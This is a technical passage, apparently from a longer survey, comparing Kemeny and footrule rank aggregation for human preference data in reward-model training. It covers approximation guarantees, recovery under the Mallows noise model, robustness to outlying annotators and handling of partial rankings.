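A developer could skip aggregation and copy the ranking of one annotator picked at random. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy list this alongside footrule aggregation as a factor-two method. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, by which the distance between two rankings is never more than the sum of their distances to any third ranking.

Let κ be the Kemeny ranking and τⱼ the ranking of annotator j. If we copy annotator j, the cost is the sum of the distances from τⱼ to everyone's rankings. We can route each of those distances through κ and average over the choice of j:

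$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} K(\tau_j,\tau_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\big[K(\tau_j,\kappa)+K(\kappa,\tau_i)\big] \;=\; 2\sum_i K(\tau_i,\kappa)$$

The right-hand side is twice the Kemeny cost. At least one annotator must have a disagreement cost no higher than the average, so copying the ranking of the annotator with the lowest cost always stays within a factor of two.

The bound is slightly better than two. The copied annotator's distance from their own ranking is zero, but the triangle inequality only bounds it by twice their distance from κ. Leaving out those terms reduces the factor to 2 − 2/n. On the previous section's family of bad profiles, footrule aggregation's ratio approaches 2 − 2/n, so no guarantee for footrule can be better than the one for a random annotator.

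Random copying does slightly worse than footrule in the original five-annotator example, with an average score of 7.2 compared with 7 for the footrule ranking.

If every pair has the same minority share q, a random annotator contradicts the majority on a fraction q of pairs on average. The factor-two guarantee allows the footrule ranking to contradict it on up to q/(1 − 2q) of pairs, which is always more. When two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, one annotator gets about 16% wrong relative to the consensus, while the guarantee allows 24%. If footrule aggregation is worth using on noisy rankings, it must be because it averages out errors, which the guarantee doesn't capture.

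### When errors do not average out

Averaging works only if annotators make different errors. *Voting rules as error-correcting codes* (Procaccia, Shah and Zick, 2016) drops that assumption. It supposes only that a true ranking exists and that the annotators' average distance from it is at most t. The results must therefore hold for the most damaging errors within that bound, even if no annotator is malicious.

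The Kemeny ranking then lies within 2t of the truth. By the triangle inequality, its distance from the truth is at most its average distance from the annotators plus the annotators' average distance from the truth. The second average is at most t by assumption. The first is also at most t, because the Kemeny ranking fits the annotators at least as well as the true ranking does. For any ranking that satisfies the factor-two bound, the first average is at most 2t, so the ranking lies within 3t of the truth. Procaccia and colleagues prove the 3t bound for copying the best-fitting annotator, and the same steps prove it for the footrule ranking.

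If annotators get an average of 6 of the 36 pairs among nine outputs wrong, the Kemeny ranking could have up to 12 wrong and the footrule ranking up to 18, which is as many as a random order would get wrong on average. If the annotators' errors were spread evenly across all the pairs, they would agree about 72% of the time, close to the InstructGPT figure, and the earlier formula would allow only 9 wrong pairs. The adversarial bound is looser because it allows errors to concentrate on the same pairs. For example, half the annotators could get the same 12 pairs wrong while the other half make no errors, so no majority would support the true order on those pairs.

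Hiring more annotators does not improve these bounds, since neither depends on the number of annotators. Procaccia and colleagues also show that no rule can do better than 2t in general. If half the annotators submit one order and half submit its reverse, every ranking fits them equally well. The true ranking could then be the reverse of whichever ranking a rule returns.

Oddly, then, the ranking of one randomly chosen annotator has an expected error of at most t, which is less than the worst-case bound for the Kemeny ranking. Procaccia and colleagues think randomised rules are often impractical, because a developer who draws one ranking could draw a bad one.

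They also designed a rule for when t is known. It lists every ranking whose average distance from the annotators' rankings is at most t, since any of these could be the truth. It then picks the ranking that minimizes the greatest distance to any ranking on the list. They tested this rule on data that Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) collected for *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ranked four images by their number of dots, or four states of a sliding-tile puzzle by how far each was from the solution. Each task had four levels of difficulty with 40 profiles per level, for 320 profiles in all, and each profile contained about 20 rankings.

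When the researchers set t to the true average error, the new rule's rankings were closer to the truth than those of 11 established rules, including Kemeny, Borda and Copeland. They then tried other values of t at one level of difficulty. The new rule still outperformed all 11 when t was moderately too high, but not always when t was too low.

This is evidence that the ranking that best fits the annotators isn't necessarily the most accurate. By definition, the Kemeny ranking had the lowest total disagreement with the annotators on every profile, yet another rule came closer to the truth. But the researchers calculated that rule's t from the correct answers, which a developer collecting preferences doesn't have. The tests also provide little evidence about what a developer loses by replacing Kemeny with footrule, because the main comparison, in Kendall distance, left out footrule aggregation.

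### Measuring the gap on the data in hand

A developer with a complete profile does not have to rely on the worst case. Since every ranking pays at least the minority votes on each pair, the Kemeny cost can't fall below their sum. Dividing the footrule ranking's cost by that sum gives an upper limit on its true ratio:

$$\frac{K(\text{footrule})}{K(\text{Kemeny})} \;\le\; \frac{K(\text{footrule})}{\sum_{\text{pairs}} \text{minority votes}}$$

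In the five-annotator example, each of the three pairs has two minority votes, for a total of 6. The footrule ranking disagrees with 7 pairwise votes, so its ratio is at most 7/6, which is the exact value. The bound from the footrule total in the previous section was 1.4. The new bound is exact whenever the majorities contain no cycle, because the Kemeny ranking then disagrees only with the minority votes.

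A cycle makes the bound looser. In the previous section's four-output example, the minority votes add up to 6 and the best footrule ranking has a Kemeny score of 8, so the bound is about 1.33, while the true ratio is 8/7. Adding the smallest margin in the cycle of A, B and C, which is one vote, raises the sum to 7 and lowers the bound to 8/7. With several cycles, we can add the smallest margin from each, provided no two cycles share a pair.

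The footrule ranking's cost minus the sum of minority votes equals the total margin of the majorities that the ranking overrules. Suppose 20 annotators rank nine outputs, with an average split of 16 to 4 across the 36 pairs. The minority votes add up to 144. If the footrule ranking costs 150, its cost is at most about 1.04 times the Kemeny optimum, and the extra six votes could come from three pairs that split 11 to 9. The factor-two guarantee alone would have allowed 144 extra votes, enough to reverse 12 pairs that split 16 to 4.

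The bound is most useful on lists too long for an exact solution. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) proves that checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, so no known method is always fast. But counting minority votes is fast at any realistic size, and if the ratio is exactly 1, the footrule ranking must be a Kemeny ranking.

### How far away the Kemeny ranking could be

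Two rankings can have similar Kemeny scores and still order many pairs differently, especially when the majorities are narrow. *Controlling the distance to a Kemeny consensus without computing it* (Jiao, Korba and Sibony, 2016) gives a method that takes any ranking and any complete profile, and computes an upper bound on the number of pairs that the ranking and a Kemeny ranking could order differently.

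Each ranking can be written as a list of +1s and −1s, one for each pair of outputs, depending on which output comes first. With m outputs there are M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the list is a point in M-dimensional space, and every ranking lies at the same distance from the origin. Averaging the annotators' points gives a point whose coordinates are the majority margins. The Kemeny ranking is the one whose point makes the smallest angle with that average.

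If a candidate ranking makes an angle θ with the average, the Kemeny ranking makes an angle of θ or less. The angle between the two rankings is therefore at most 2θ. The squared straight-line distance between two rankings' points is four times their Kendall distance, and some trigonometry gives

$$K(\text{candidate}, \text{Kemeny}) \le M\sin^2\theta$$

for θ up to 90 degrees. Since Kendall distance is a whole number, we can round the result down.

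In the five-annotator example, every pair is decided three to two. The footrule ranking ACB agrees with the majority on two pairs and disagrees on one, so cos θ = 1/3 and the bound on its distance from a Kemeny ranking is 3 × 8/9, which rounds down to 2. The true distance is 1. For ABC the angle is zero, which proves, without checking any other ranking, that ABC is the only Kemeny ranking.

Noise affects this bound differently from the factor of two. If every pair has the same minority share q and a ranking reverses a fraction f of the consensus pairs, then cos θ = 1 − 2f, which does not depend on q. More noise shortens the average without changing its direction, as long as the majority still leads on every pair. The bound is then 4f(1 − f) of all pairs, so the limit for a ranking that reverses 5% of them is 19%, whether annotators agree 90% of the time or 60%.

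Uneven margins make the limit looser, because the average no longer points exactly toward any ranking. Jiao and colleagues tried the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which form 45 pairs. They showed that the Kemeny ranking differs from the Borda ranking on at most 14 pairs, and the limit for Copeland was the same. The limit was 37 for a ranking copied from one person at random and 41 for an arbitrary ranking. Their sushi results do not include footrule aggregation, but a developer could run the same calculation on a footrule ranking. Since a limit of 14 allows nearly a third of the pairs to differ, the method is better on data like these at detecting a poor consensus than at confirming a good one.

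## Do the two rules recover the true ranking from noisy annotators?

If a true ranking exists and annotators make independent random errors, both rules recover it once enough annotators have ranked the outputs. Kemeny aggregation needs the fewest annotators. Footrule aggregation needs more, though the difference is small when annotators agree as often as they did for InstructGPT. These results assume a specific model of how annotators make mistakes.

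### The Mallows model

The Mallows model starts from a true ranking σ\*. An annotator compares every pair of outputs and orders each one correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half. If the answers form a cycle, the annotator starts again. The probability of submitting a ranking σ is then

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{\varphi^{K(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where K is the Kendall distance and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each pair that σ gets wrong multiplies its probability by φ. At φ = 0 everyone submits the true ranking, and at φ = 1 every order is equally likely.

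An annotator puts two outputs that are neighbours in the true ranking in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), and does so more often for outputs further apart. With three outputs, two annotators agree on 73% of pairs when φ = 0.25, which was the InstructGPT rate, and on 63% when φ = 0.4, which was the rate Anthropic reported. Longer lists have a larger share of pairs that are far apart and therefore easier to order, so with nine outputs two annotators agree on 74% of pairs even when φ = 0.5.

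If n annotators rank independently, the probability of the whole profile is the product of their individual probabilities:

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) = \frac{\varphi^{\,\sum_i K(\tau_i,\sigma^*)}}{Z^n}$$

The exponent is the total disagreement between σ\* and the profile. Since φ is below one, the profile is most probable when this total is lowest. The Kemeny ranking minimizes the total, so it is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking, and a developer can compute it without knowing φ.

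The most likely ranking may still have less than a 50% chance of being correct. In the original five-annotator example, if all six rankings were equally plausible beforehand and φ is 0.5, the Kemeny ranking ABC has a 38% chance of being the true ranking, and the footrule ranking ACB has a 19% chance.

The relative likelihood of two rankings also depends on the difference between their total disagreements with the annotators, whereas the factor-two guarantee limits the ratio. In the earlier nine-output example, the better footrule ranking has only 1.4 times the minimum number of disagreements, but at φ = 0.5 its 12 extra disagreements make it 2¹², or 4,096, times less likely than the Kemeny ranking to be the true one. Annotators who followed the Mallows model would rarely produce such a profile, so it is more useful to ask how often each rule recovers the true ranking from typical profiles.

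### How many annotators the Kemeny ranking needs

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, proved that no rule needs fewer Mallows annotators than Kemeny to return the true ranking with a given probability, provided Kemeny breaks ties at random. Picking the most likely ranking for each profile, as Kemeny does, maximises a rule's average success over all possible true rankings. Kemeny also treats all rankings alike, so its success rate is the same whichever one is true, and another rule could do better for some true rankings only by doing worse for others.

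The second half of that argument is necessary. The paper gives a small example outside the Mallows model with three possible truths, one of which the maximum-likelihood rule never returns. That rule therefore has a lower minimum success rate than another rule that sometimes returns the missing truth.

The number of annotators grows only with the logarithm of the number of outputs. Each pair's majority is correct unless at least half the annotators get that pair wrong, and the chance of that falls exponentially as annotators are added. If every majority is correct, the majorities form the true order and Kemeny returns it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that the true order emerges with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

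$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}\right)^2 \ln\frac{m(m-1)}{2\varepsilon}$$

At φ = 0.5, 119 annotators are enough to recover the order of nine outputs with 95% probability, and 204 are enough for ninety. These are upper limits, and a normal approximation suggests that about 50 would be enough for nine outputs. Even 50 is far more people than any developer in the first section asked to judge a prompt, so none of them could reliably recover the full order of nine outputs at this noise level.

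The same bound holds for every rule that returns the majority order whenever the majorities contain no cycle. Caragiannis and colleagues show that Copeland is such a rule and prove that no rule of any kind can improve on logarithmic growth.

Plurality, which ranks outputs by how many annotators put them first, does far worse. Under Mallows noise, each output is φ times as likely to come first as the one just above it in the true ranking. With nine outputs and φ = 0.5, about one annotator in 511 puts the worst output first, and about one in 255 the second worst. In most profiles, the first-place counts therefore give no information about which of those two is better, and the number of annotators plurality needs to recover the true ranking grows exponentially with the number of outputs. This is a reason to ask annotators for more than their favourite if the reward model has to learn about poor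 outputs as well as good ones.

Without the Mallows assumption, even a very large sample may not determine the Kemeny ranking. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) shows that if a population splits almost evenly on every pair, a tiny error in the estimated shares, even one caused by leaving out a single person, can reverse the whole ranking. The reversed ranking still fits the population almost equally well, because its extra disagreement cannot exceed the total error in those shares.

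Their general method needs a lot of data to guarantee even a good fit. For nine outputs, it needs about 18,850 judgments on each pair to have a 95% probability of coming within one disagreement per person of the optimum. Recovering the ranking under the Mallows model takes so few annotators because the model rules out near-even splits, as long as φ is well below one.

### Why footrule also finds the true ranking

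Let sₖ(c) be the number of annotators who put output c in their top k. Output a position-dominates output b if sₖ(a) is greater than sₖ(b) for every k from 1 to m − 1, meaning that more annotators put a first, more put it in their top two, and so on. A rule is consistent with position dominance if it returns the dominance order whenever one output in every pair position-dominates the other.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every such rule returns the true ranking with probability approaching one as the number of Mallows annotators grows. They show that this family includes Borda, all other positional scoring rules, and the Bucklin rule, which ranks outputs by how far down the lists one must go before a majority has included them. They do not say whether the footrule rule belongs to the family, but a short derivation shows that it does.

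Recall that W(c, p) is the total footrule cost of putting output c at position p. Moving c down from p to p + 1 takes it one place further from every annotator who has it in the top p, and one place closer to everyone else. So

$$W(c,p+1) - W(c,p) = s_p(c) - \big(n - s_p(c)\big) = 2s_p(c) - n$$

Now suppose a ranking puts b at position p and a lower down at position r, even though a position-dominates b. Exchanging them lowers the total cost by

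$$2\sum_{k=p}^{r-1}\big(s_k(a) - s_k(b)\big)$$

Every term in the sum is positive, so the original ranking was not a footrule ranking. A footrule ranking therefore always puts a dominant output above the output it dominates, and the theorem applies.

Caragiannis and colleagues use an example with eleven annotators to show that no rule can be consistent with both position dominance and majority order. Four annotators rank ABC, two BAC, three BCA and two CAB. Majorities prefer A to B by six to five, A to C by six to five and B to C by nine to two, so the Kemeny ranking is ABC. But five annotators rank B first and four rank A first, while nine place B in the top two and eight place A there. Position dominance gives BAC, which is also the footrule ranking, with a total footrule distance of 22 against 24 for ABC. BAC has 13 pairwise disagreements with the annotators, one more than the minimum,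 which ABC achieves.

Under the Mallows model, the Kemeny and footrule rankings differ less as annotators are added, because both converge on the true ranking. If the two rankings still clearly differ with a very large number of annotators, that is evidence that a single Mallows model does not describe the annotators.

Both rules also work under some other kinds of noise. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that both families recover the truth in the limit whenever a ranking's probability falls as its Kendall distance from the truth rises, however quickly it falls. The same holds for footrule distance. If the probability were proportional to φ^F instead of φ^K, the footrule ranking would be the maximum-likelihood estimate, by the same calculation as before. Kemeny's likelihood advantage therefore comes from assuming that people make errors pair by pair, and a developer has no particular reason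 to expect that assumption to hold exactly.

*Modal Ranking*, by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, gives a still more general guarantee, but one of little practical use. It studies the rule that returns the complete ranking annotators submit most often. Within a very large family of voting rules, only this one recovers the true ranking as the number of annotators grows without bound, for every noise model in which rankings closer to the truth are more probable, under any measure of closeness. But nine outputs can be ordered in so many ways that every ranking in a realistic profile would probably appear only once.

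### Three outputs

With three outputs, a ranking with x at the top and z at the bottom has a footrule total of 4n minus twice the sum of x's first places and z's last places. Footrule aggregation therefore chooses the top and bottom outputs that maximise this sum. In the original five-annotator example, A has three first places, B has two last places and C has one last place, so the footrule ranking is ACB.

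Let the true ranking be ABC. At φ = 0.5, an annotator's chances of putting each output in each position are as follows.

| Output | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |

With many annotators and low enough noise, the median positions are 1, 2 and 3, which gives the true order, ABC. At φ = 0.9, A comes first with probability only 0.369, B with 0.332 and C with 0.299. All three medians are then 2, so sorting by median gives a three-way tie. Footrule matching still gives the true order because it uses the full distribution of positions. The expected footrule distance per annotator is lowest for ABC, at 2.52, compared with 2.60 for the next best orders, BAC and ACB.

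That small difference takes many annotators to detect. By a normal approximation, footrule needs about 2,000 annotators at φ = 0.9 to recover the order with 95% probability, and Kemeny needs about 1,400. At φ = 0.5, they need about 37 and 31.

Footrule needs more annotators because it ignores some of their judgments. To decide whether A or B goes first, it compares how many annotators put each one first, so an annotator who puts C first doesn't affect the choice. Kemeny counts that annotator's judgment of A and B. Under the Mallows model, this judgment is just as reliable as anyone else's, because annotators who wrongly put C first still order A and B correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ). Footrule uses 86% of annotators for this choice at φ = 0.5, and 70% at φ = 0.9.

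Real prompts rarely get more than a few annotators. With three annotators and three outputs, there are only 216 possible combinations of rankings, so we can calculate each rule's chance of returning the exact true order, breaking ties at random.

| φ | Two annotators agree | One annotator | Borda | Footrule | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 61.0% | 75.8% | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 45.8% | 57.9% | 58.4% | 60.8% |
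| 0.5 | 58% | 38.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 19.4% | 20.6% | 20.4% | 20.8% |

At InstructGPT's agreement rate, going from one annotator to three raises the chance of recovering the true ranking by 16 percentage points with footrule and 18 with Kemeny. Adding two annotators therefore matters much more than the choice of rule. At φ = 0.9, adding annotators helps little with either rule. A random order would be right 16.7% of the time.

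On Mallows noise, footrule aggregation clearly beats copying a random annotator, because it averages out the annotators' independent errors. The factor-two guarantee could not establish this advantage.

### Longer lists

Footrule's disadvantage can grow with the number of outputs. To choose between the two best outputs for first place, it relies on annotators who put one of them first, and their share is

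$$\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^m}$$

With nine outputs, this share is 94% at φ = 0.25 and 75% at φ = 0.5, but only 31% at φ = 0.9. To decide which of the top two outputs is better, footrule would therefore need about a third more annotators than Kemeny at φ = 0.5 and more than three times as many at φ = 0.9.

Caragiannis and colleagues give no bound on the number of annotators footrule needs, but one follows from the exchange argument above. Suppose a footrule ranking first differs from the true ranking at position p. The output that belongs at p is then further down, at some position r, and a worse output is at p. Because a footrule ranking has the lowest footrule total, exchanging the two outputs cannot reduce that total. So if every exchange of this kind would reduce the total, the footrule ranking must be the true one.

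The expected saving per annotator from such an exchange stays above a positive constant that depends on φ but not on the length of the list, because the probability that an annotator's top p outputs are exactly the right ones stays bounded away from zero however long the list is. A single annotator can change the saving by at most 2(m − 1) in either direction, so, by Hoeffding's inequality, a number of annotators proportional to m² ln(m/ε) is enough.

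This bound has the same form as the one Caragiannis and colleagues prove for Borda. Both are upper limits and could be far too pessimistic, because the argument allows every annotator to move outputs the full length of the list, which rarely happens under Mallows noise.

Local Kemenization, which repairs a ranking by local swaps, removes the problem because it uses the pairwise judgments that the footrule matching does not use. If the majorities contain no cycle, it produces the majority order from any starting ranking. A repaired footrule ranking is therefore consistent with majority order, and the logarithmic bound for Kemeny applies to it too.

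### Outlying annotators

Some annotators may answer carelessly, misunderstand the task or deliberately try to change the result. Suppose many honest annotators submit rankings that follow the Mallows model, while a group of outliers all submit whichever ranking does most to lift the second-best output, B, above the best, A.

Under Kemeny aggregation, each outlier adds one judgment for B over A. The honest annotators prefer A by a margin of (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), so B overtakes A once outliers make up more than (1 − φ)/2 of all annotators. Under footrule aggregation, each outlier adds one first place for B. Under Borda, an outlier who puts B first and A last changes the difference between their scores by m − 1, so each outlier has far more influence on a long list. The table gives the share of outliers needed for B to overtake A with nine outputs.

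| φ | Honest annotators agree | Borda | Footrule | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88% | 9% | 36% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

At low and moderate noise, footrule is almost as hard to manipulate as Kemeny and much harder than Borda. It counts how many annotators place an output in the top p, so an extreme placement has no more effect on that count than a mild one. An idealised Bradley-Terry fit orders outputs by Borda score, so training directly on everyone's comparisons shares Borda's vulnerability to manipulation. This is the best argument so far for footrule aggregation over the default method, but it assumes enough honest annotators for sampling error not to matter, and with three annotators a single outlier is a third of the group.

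At φ = 0.9, the advantage over Borda disappears. Honest annotators then spread their first-place votes so widely that a small group can change the outcome of the count.

### Simulations

Simulations support the theory for Kemeny. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) computed exact Kemeny rankings for 1,000 simulated profiles at each of two noise levels, with 50 Mallows rankings of eight AI agents in each profile. At φ = 0.3, the Kemeny ranking always matched the true ranking. At φ = 0.6, it got an average of 0.5% of pairs wrong. The true ranking had the same disagreement cost as the Kemeny ranking in 822 of these profiles and a slightly higher cost in the other 178.

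Lanctot and colleagues did not test footrule, but the formulas above give a rough prediction. At φ = 0.6, with eight agents and 50 rankings, a majority vote puts the two best agents in the wrong order about 3% of the time, while a comparison of first places does so about 7% of the time. An unrepaired footrule ranking should therefore make noticeably more mistakes at the top than a Kemeny ranking, even with 50 rankings.

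In the same paper's main experiments, each method received noisy numerical scores for two agents on one task at a time. On simulated data with φ = 0.3, averaging the scores had the lowest error of any method, getting 0.2% of pairs wrong on average over 10,000 rounds, against 1.0% for a method based on Kemeny. On scores from 57 Atari games, averaging got 26% wrong and the Kemeny method 1.2%. The simulated scores all came from one common scale, whereas the spread of agents' scores differs greatly between Atari games. The Atari comparison favours Kemeny, however, because the true ranking was unknown and the researchers used the agents' Kemeny ranking over the 57 games as the correct answer.

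Kemeny's optimality also concerns only the chance of getting the whole ranking right, whereas a developer may care more about how many pairs are wrong on average. De Weerdt, Gerding and Stein (2016) show in *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error* that the ranking with the smallest expected distance from the truth can differ from the maximum-likelihood ranking. In their experiments, Copeland had a smaller error than Kemeny on both Mallows and real data. Their Mallows simulations used six items, between 5 and 50 voters and φ = 0.67, and many votes left items out, so the result may not carry over to complete rankings.

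How a rule turns scores into a ranking can also affect how well it recovers the true ranking. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2023) compared sorting items by score with repeatedly choosing a winner, removing it and recalculating the scores. It found evidence that the second approach is the best of the scoring methods studied for detecting the true ranking. A developer who wants to keep Borda's simplicity could try this approach before moving to Kemeny or footrule.

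Much of the experimental literature measures how close a fast method comes to the lowest possible disagreement with the input rankings, rather than whether it recovers the true ranking. Schalekamp and van Zuylen divide most such methods into those that use positions (such as footrule matching), those that sort by comparisons (such as KwikSort) and those that search locally for improvements (such as local Kemenization). In *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms, and found that problems fall into three regimes, with strong, weak or no consensus. They recommend different methods for each and offer a fast test to identify which regime a problem is in. Integer programming, local search, and branch and bound (a form of exhaustive search that skips candidates that cannot be optimal) performed well in their tests.

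Those results help a developer who has already decided to use Kemeny, but they are weaker evidence about accuracy. When annotators have no consensus, many rankings fit almost equally well, so finding the exact minimum is unlikely to be worth much effort.

### Rankings by people and by models

Mao and colleagues ran Mechanical Turk experiments with dots and sliding puzzles, which are useful because the correct order is known and the errors are human. They concluded that noisy human voting can differ from what popular theoretical models predict. Caragiannis and colleagues cite those experiments as evidence that real noise can be far from the Mallows model, so they looked for rules that work under many kinds of noise.

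Mao and colleagues also simulated a different model, in which each item has a true strength and voters perceive it with a normally distributed error. They generated 100,000 profiles of ten voters and four items, with neighbouring items between 0.1 and 0.4 apart in strength. If the errors have a variance of one, a single voter orders two neighbours correctly only 53% to 61% of the time. The error rate in this model depends on the difference in strength between two items, whereas the Mallows model gives all neighbours the same error rate. Outputs sampled from one language model can be nearly identical or very different, so the strength model seems to suit preference data better.

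The closest evidence for language model outputs comes from *LLMs Judge Themselves*, in which models rank one another's answers. For each question, *LLMs Judge Themselves* measured how well the combined ranking from six models matched those models' order on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The average correlations on a set of general questions were as follows.

| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
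| Best single judge | 0.313 | 0.291 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |

Dodgson ranks each item by how few swaps of neighbouring items in the voters' lists would make it a Condorcet winner. Kemeny did best on the first measure and came just behind Dodgson on the second. On elementary maths problems, Kemeny's average Pearson correlation was 0.695, compared with 0.670 for Borda and 0.645 for the best single judge.

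These differences are too small to show that Kemeny is more accurate. The researchers also tested what they call Kendall aggregation, which is the same as Kemeny when every ranking is complete. Its Pearson score on the general questions was 0.345, which is 0.022 below Kemeny's. Ties, missing ranks or details of the code can therefore shift the result by nearly as much as the 0.025 gap between Kemeny and Copeland. The results also vary widely from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 0.54 for Kemeny.

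The leaderboard is also an imperfect target, because it gives one overall order of the six models, and a model near the top can still write the worst answer to a particular question. A method that ranked the answers to that question perfectly would then lose points.

This comparison did not include footrule. It included a similar-looking rule labelled "Spearman", but that rule minimises squared differences in position, which gives the same order as Borda when rankings are complete. Footrule minimises absolute differences, so it depends on medians and is much less sensitive to one extreme ranking. The Spearman results therefore cannot be used as evidence of how footrule performs.

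## What happens when annotators rank only some outputs or contradict themselves?

The results so far assume that each annotator ranks all the outputs in a strict order. Annotators often skip outputs, name only a few favourites, declare ties, or compare pairs one at a time and give answers that don't fit any order. The effect on footrule aggregation depends on which of these happens.

| What annotators provide | Does the factor-two guarantee hold? | Can matching find the footrule ranking? |
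|---|---|---|
| Partial rankings, which say nothing about the other outputs | Yes | No |
| Top lists, where omitted outputs count as worse | Yes | Yes, with new costs |
| Complete rankings with ties | Yes | No |
| Pairwise answers that form a cycle | No, footrule distance is undefined | No |

Kemeny aggregation works in all four cases, because it needs only the number of annotators who prefer each output to each other output.

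### Partial rankings

To compare a partial ranking with a consensus, Dwork and colleagues delete from the consensus every output the annotator did not rank. If the consensus is ABCD and an annotator says only that D is better than B, the shortened consensus is BD, so K = 1 and F = 2. Both rankings now cover the same outputs, so K ≤ F ≤ 2K holds for each annotator. Summing over annotators gives the same chain of inequalities as before, so the footrule ranking's total K is still at most twice the Kemeny ranking's.

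However, matching can no longer find that footrule ranking. It requires each output's contribution to the footrule distance to depend only on that output's own position, but B's position in the shortened consensus also depends on where D is. Dwork and colleagues state that finding the footrule ranking in this case is equivalent to the feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard.

When every annotator compares just two outputs, the footrule distance is always twice the Kendall distance, so footrule and Kemeny aggregation give the same rankings. Finding them means solving the feedback arc set problem, which here is to overrule as few comparisons as possible so that no cycle remains. A developer with only pairwise comparisons therefore gains nothing by switching from Kemeny to footrule.

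*A Compendium of Subset Search Problems and Reductions* (2025) gives a version of Karp's proof that the problem is hard. The proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. In its simplest form, each point v becomes two outputs, v₀ and v₁, with one comparison that favours v₀. Each link between u and v adds two more comparisons, u₁ over v₀ and v₁ over u₀, which complete a cycle through the four outputs. Any ranking must overrule at least one comparison in each cycle, and overruling the comparison between v₀ and v₁ breaks every cycle through v. The fewest comparisons a ranking can overrule therefore equals the size of the smallest cover, so a fast method for aggregating pairs would also solve vertex cover quickly.

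The Kemeny ranking is also harder to approximate when comparisons are sparse. Dwork and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Even, Naor, Schieber and Sudan, whose approximation factor grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of outputs. The scheme that gets arbitrarily close to the minimum Kemeny cost on complete rankings needs annotators to compare all pairs about equally often. Mathieu and Mauras state the condition as a requirement that the least-compared pair have at least a fraction b of the comparisons that the most-compared pair has. The running time rises very steeply as b falls. If annotators never compared some pair, b is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

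Local Kemenization also offers less protection when rankings are partial. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B, one prefers B to C, and a hundred prefer C to A. Local Kemenization leaves the ranking ABC unchanged, because the only annotator who compared each neighbouring pair agrees with its order. ABC therefore still disagrees with 100 annotators, while BCA would disagree with only one. Dwork and colleagues use a similar example to show that the ratio between the disagreements left by local Kemenization and the minimum possible can be arbitrarily large. The procedure can also stop too early on sparse data, since an output can't move past a neighbour that nobody has compared it with.

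The dynamic program from the second section still finds the exact Kemeny ranking for nine outputs, because it needs only vote counts, which partial rankings supply.

### Scaled footrule

Dwork and colleagues also propose a fast substitute, scaled footrule, which replaces each position with a fraction of the list's length. If annotator i ranked |τᵢ| outputs and there are m in total, placing output c at position p costs

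$$W(c,p) = \sum_{i \text{ ranked } c} \left| \frac{\tau_i(c)}{|\tau_i|} - \frac{p}{m} \right|$$

This cost depends only on c's own position, so matching works again. But the guarantee no longer holds, even without noise. For example, suppose one annotator says A > B, one says B > C and three say C > D. In each pair, the winner's scaled position is 0.5 and the loser's is 1.

| Output | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
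|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| D | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

The matching returns A > C > B > D, with a total of 1.25, compared with 1.75 for A > B > C > D. The returned ranking contradicts the annotator who preferred B to C, even though A > B > C > D contradicts no annotator. It therefore has one disagreement when the minimum is zero, so no constant-factor bound can hold.

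The method misranks B and C because it doesn't account for the strength of their opponents. C won three of its four comparisons, but all three wins were against D, which won no comparisons. B won one of two, but its loss was to A. Local Kemenization corrects this particular ranking by moving B above C.

The scaling also has a flaw with lists of two. Winners get 0.5 and losers get 1, so no comparison places an output in the top half of the consensus. Moving an output up from the middle adds the same amount to the total distance for each of its comparisons, whether it won or lost. The matching therefore fills the top places with the outputs that annotators compared least. If three annotators say A > B, one says B > C and one says C > D, the rankings C > A > D > B and D > A > C > B tie for the lowest total. A won all three of its comparisons but comes second in both rankings, and the second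 ranking puts D first even though it lost its only comparison. Measuring positions from the middle of each slot, so that winners get 0.25 and losers get 0.75, would put A first but would still put C above B in both examples.

Scaled footrule did much better in a web search test. Dwork and colleagues merged the first 100 results from each of seven search engines for 38 queries. They then measured the average Kendall distance from the merged ranking to the engines' lists, as a share of the maximum.

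| Method | Kendall distance | After local Kemenization |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.221 | 0.214 |
| Markov chain 1 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| Markov chain 2 | 0.131 | 0.128 |
| Markov chain 3 | 0.116 | 0.114 |
| Scaled footrule | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Markov chain 4 | **0.105** | **0.104** |

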